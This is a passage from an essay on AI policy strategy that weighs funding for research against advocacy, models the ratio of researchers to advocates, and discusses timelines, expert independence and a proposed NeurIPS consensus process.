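One commenter on the series replied that a field should propose far more policies than it drafts, because some will turn out to be impractical or harmful. The commenter quickly assessed the eleven policies and judged only four clearly good. Green-Lowe accepted that there should be five or ten ideas for every draft, but objected to devoting five or ten times as many hours to ideas as to drafting. The objection seems right, since having an idea should take much less time than working out who will enforce it.

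The history of SB 53 conflicts with a strict reading of Green-Lowe's ranking, which places commentary three steps from any effect. Comments in an expert report led a committee to add a yearly public summary of AI incidents to the bill. Green-Lowe makes an exception for cases where a well-drafted proposal already has competent advocates and powerful politicians are listening to them. Such cases are more common now than when he wrote in May 2025, with state legislatures now passing hundreds of technology laws a year. Commentary on pending bills has probably gained more value since then than general theory has.

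### Is political will the bottleneck?

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argues more broadly that researchers have already identified many useful safety measures, and that companies don't adopt them because few people in power believe the danger is real. One of his examples is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop somebody from buying the ingredients of a dangerous virus. The US government's AI Action Plan mentioned this screening, but it is still not mandatory.

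He also cites ratings by SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores how well companies manage AI risks. Anthropic got the highest score, 35%. A company that combined every good practice found in the industry would get 59%. The gap between these figures supports Segerie's argument, because at least one company already uses each of those practices. But the remaining 41 points are for things that no company does, and the scores don't show whether companies are unwilling to do them or don't know how.

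*Position* (2024), a paper calling for more technical research and talent in AI governance, gives reasons to fear the second possibility. Without suitable tools and staff, rules such as compulsory registration or approval before release could burden researchers and protect the largest companies from competition without making products safer. The US government's response to Mythos illustrates the problem, because officials wanted to restrict the model before they had a framework for testing it.

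One of Segerie's readers doubted that current best practices were enough. Segerie answered that he wasn't claiming they would make a superintelligent system safe. Measures such as incident reporting and outside testing would show whether stronger ones were needed, and companies have little reason to volunteer that information. This is a good argument for rules that produce evidence, but a weaker one for costly rules whose effects nobody has tested.

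Another objection is that early rules may lock in a bad approach. Segerie attributes this view to the policy writer Dean Ball and thinks their disagreement depends mainly on the probability of disaster. He argues that if the chance of AI taking control from humans is about one in two, the risk of doing nothing far exceeds the risk of a flawed law. But greater danger also makes it more harmful to adopt a flawed law that displaces a better one. Lawmakers can keep copying a temporary figure after the reason for it has gone, as happened with the 10^26 threshold.

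Segerie also relies on estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% with roughly today's effort and 7% under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt later revised the second figure to about 19%. Even if these numbers are right, they estimate the benefit of a great deal of political will, and don't show how much of it one more advocate would create. Segerie cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that a single meeting with a minister's chief of staff achieves almost nothing, and that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people.

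Advocacy can also do harm. One commenter on Green-Lowe's series thought that President Biden's adoption of AI safety proposals had permanently turned Republicans against them. Green-Lowe thought the opposition was weaker than that and advised advocates to find sponsors in both parties before endorsing a bill. The Trump administration's return to testing models suggests he was right that the opposition could fade, although the administration changed course only in response to an alarming new model.

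### What the ratio can and cannot show

The comparison of three researchers with one advocate sounds as though it should settle where the next salary goes. A simple model shows why it doesn't. Suppose that results depend on the number of researchers, R, and the number of advocates, A:

results = R^a × A^b

The exponents a and b describe how strongly results respond to each kind of staff. One more advocate raises results by a fraction of about b/A, and one more researcher by about a/R. Dividing the first by the second gives

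value of one advocate ÷ value of one researcher = (b/a) × (R/A)

The table applies this to a field with three researchers per advocate.

| a (research) | b (advocacy) | Value of one more advocate, in researchers | Best number of researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 9 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 9 |

If results respond equally to research and advocacy, the field should hire advocates, because one more advocate would add as much as three more researchers. If results respond three times as strongly to research as to advocacy, the field already has the best balance. Segerie wants one to three advocates per researcher, which would be best only if results responded one to three times as strongly to advocacy as to research.

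The size of the gain depends on the exponents as well as the ratio of researchers to advocates. If ten of the 202.5 researchers in Green-Lowe's count became equally capable advocates, results would rise by about 6% with equal exponents, but by only 0.3% with exponents of 0.75 for research and 0.25 for advocacy.

Other evidence with some bearing on the exponents favours hiring advocates. In December 2024, Green-Lowe met at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Telling them this took no new research. One good paper on whistleblowers can also serve every advocate for several years, so the stock of usable research is larger than a count of current researchers suggests. Each legislator, meanwhile, may need several briefings.

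One argument for continuing to do research is that AI papers go out of date quickly, and nobody can analyse a bill before it is written. Some research also makes each hour of advocacy more productive. A professional advocate who commented on Segerie's post described a Social Change Lab trial with about 3,500 participants, in which reading about AI-enabled warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. Advocates might use that result to decide what to discuss first in a meeting.

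The model also treats people as interchangeable, although a researcher who dislikes meetings may be a poor lobbyist. And it can't produce a negative result, even though advocates can make things worse by getting a harmful law passed.

### How much time is there?

Research has often taken a decade or more to change how officials think about an issue, but some forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, expect AI to surpass people at most intellectual work within a few years. If these forecasters are right, researchers who rely on this slow process may influence officials only after others have made the relevant decisions.

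Some AI concepts have moved faster. California's law requiring large developers to publish safety policies came only two years after METR proposed that companies adopt them. But companies and governments wanted such policies, so two years may be close to the fastest that an idea can become law. Legislation can be slow even after an idea has support. Green-Lowe estimated that a federal bill introduced in May 2025 with massive backing might lead to working regulations by October 2027. A similar bill introduced in December 2026 would take effect around May 2029.

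Short timelines favour text that officials can use as soon as a policy window opens. A reader of Segerie's post suggested this too, citing the economist Milton Friedman's idea that plans become useful mainly after circumstances change. Segerie partly agreed, but said that in a crisis officials choose plans that already have champions and come from people they trust. RAND had both a proposal and access before President Biden's executive order, so its experience is consistent with both accounts.

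This advice is compatible with Dafoe's warning about plans written years ahead because the two concern different kinds of plan. A clause on incident reporting for an existing state agency depends on far fewer unpredictable circumstances than a treaty between rival powers, and an author can revise it every year.

Revision matters because most drafts will go unused for a long time. If a window for a particular policy has a 10% chance of opening each year, it has a 27% chance of opening within three years and a 65% chance within ten. A draft that becomes obsolete after three years will probably do so before a window opens. An institute would do better to keep short drafts on several subjects up to date than to perfect one.

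An institute that works only on drafting risks running out of ideas. Researchers were comparing AI models by training compute before governments had any reason to regulate it, and that work would have seemed far from policy at the time. If transformative AI arrives within three years, cutting such research may do little harm. If it takes fifteen, the field could run short of new ideas just as its existing ones stop working. Nobody knows which will happen, so some long-term research is worth keeping, even for people who expect rapid change.

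Advocates who base their case on something happening by a certain date risk losing credibility if it doesn't. They can avoid this by recommending measures that would be useful whether it happens sooner or later, such as protection for whistleblowers.

### Can an advocate stay independent?

A researcher who starts campaigning may lose the reputation for neutrality that made officials listen. Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007) distinguishes honest brokers from issue advocates, two of the four roles it describes for experts.

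A pure scientist publishes a study of how compute relates to test scores and leaves officials to find it. A science arbiter answers a committee's factual question, such as how many existing models exceed 10^25 FLOP. An issue advocate argues for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. An honest broker sets out several choices, perhaps including a revenue test and a capability test, and explains which companies each would cover and which dangerous models it might miss.

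Pielke considers all four roles legitimate. The first two suit questions where people share a goal and the facts are fairly certain. AI policy often meets neither condition, which leaves advocacy and honest brokering. Pielke objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which experts present a political preference as though science required it. He also thinks honest brokering usually needs a group with different views, since one person's list of options tends to reflect that person's preferences.

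Green-Lowe tells researchers to name the proposal they think best rather than list options, because politicians are too busy to compare alternatives. The evidence from California on this advice is mixed. The working group took no position on any bill, which made its report easier for Governor Newsom to embrace but also let opponents of SB 53 quote it. A report that endorsed Senator Wiener's bill would have been clearer but might have been much less useful to the governor.

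Researchers can take a position and still analyse the issue fairly. American tax law limits lobbying by charities but lets them publish research that favours a policy if it contains a "sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts". A think tank can therefore recommend a threshold and also give the best case against it.

Concealment seems a greater threat to trust. Segerie reports that almost all the think tanks whose members speak freely to him about extinction are vague about it in public. His own organisation removed a page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now considers a mistake. An official who later learns what an adviser really thinks has reason to doubt the rest of the advice. Segerie accepts that open campaigners may lose invitations to technical and diplomatic meetings, and suggests that some organisations specialise in campaigning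 and others in working with officials. This is sensible as long as the insiders don't misrepresent their views.

### A scientific consensus on AI policy

Rishi Bommasani, the first author listed on California's expert report, proposes a way to keep scientific assessment separate from campaigning. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that the leading AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in person in 2024, should organise the search for agreement. Bommasani suggests starting with three trials: a permanent working group, a special track for papers that try to establish consensus, and public debates with surveys before and after.

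The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Its scientists aim to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". They reach agreement through discussion instead of voting, and use standard terms for degrees of uncertainty where they can't agree. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misstate the evidence.

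Bommasani wants to begin with technical questions, such as which tests of AI models are trustworthy. The EU's AI Act requires some developers to use state-of-the-art evaluations, but no agreed list exists. Scientists could judge whether a test measures what it is supposed to and estimate what it costs to run. Legislators would still decide how much cost to impose. A shared assessment might also give both American parties a common source, since their committees and allied think tanks rarely cite the same computer science papers.

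Some researchers will think that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, or that the field is too divided to agree. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that people who disagree about the risks can still agree on how to measure them. The conference's ties to industry are a harder problem. AI companies help fund NeurIPS, employ many of its attendees and have a presence in its leadership. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review, but companies have far more to gain from an official position on regulation than from one accepted paper.

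Consensus reports also tend to concentrate on expected outcomes, where agreement is easiest, and may play down extreme ones. Bommasani acknowledges that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A consensus report could therefore cover least the dangers that most worry Green-Lowe and Segerie, and an official might wrongly conclude that those dangers are small. Publishing the range of expert estimates alongside the points of agreement would reduce this risk.

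The United Nations has since created its own panel on AI, whose role UN News (2026) describes as scientific rather than regulatory. Its 40 members serve independently of any government or company, according to the United Nations, and governments received its preliminary findings in July 2026. When the Secretary-General presented the report, he drew the political lesson that governments should "not wait" (United Nations, 2026). The panel could assess the evidence while a politician advocated for action. But because the findings and the appeal came in the same presentation, a government that dislikes shared rules may treat the speech as evidence that the panel has taken sides.

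### Practices the evidence supports

Researchers are more likely to influence policy if they work on decisions that officials have already scheduled. Similarly, American cities more readily changed letters they already sent than started sending new ones. California reviews the 10^26 threshold every year, so a short paper on what should replace it would have an official reader each time.

The advice also has to arrive before the bargaining ends. Lennart Heim's suggestion about the wording of the EU threshold came too late, whereas California's working group timed its reports to suit the Legislature. Delivering the advice in person helps too, since briefings changed what some Brazilian mayors and American state legislators did. An author who can't get a meeting can still write for the committee analyst, who may quote a clear paragraph in the case for an amendment.

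Authors should put a recommendation and its main qualification in the same sentence. California's legislators dropped the word "unclear" from the experts' description of the evidence, and a committee cited the experts' criticism of compute thresholds to support a revenue test the experts had advised against. A sentence such as "add a second test, but do not base it on company size" would have been harder to misuse.

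Researchers should disclose who pays them and which policies they already support. Casper and colleagues criticised a prominent article on evidence-based AI policy for leaving out its writers' company positions, and coverage of the Horizon fellowships focused on their funders. Disclosure helps legislators decide how carefully to check an argument.

Institutes also need better records of their own influence. Before a legislative session, an institute could write down which clauses it hopes to change and how it expects them to read without its help. Afterwards, an outsider could compare these predictions with the drafts and interview the staff who wrote them, covering failures as well as successes. In many of the assessments that Newson and colleagues reviewed, investigators questioned only the researchers.

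Funders could test the balance between research and advocacy by randomly dividing several hundred state legislative offices into three groups. One would receive nothing, another a briefing based on existing research, and the third a briefing with new analysis of a bill before the office's legislature. Comparing the first two groups would show what advocacy achieves with existing research, and comparing the last two would show how much new research adds. The best outcome to measure would be whether an office proposed or supported a specific amendment, since offices can express interest in a briefing without acting on it.
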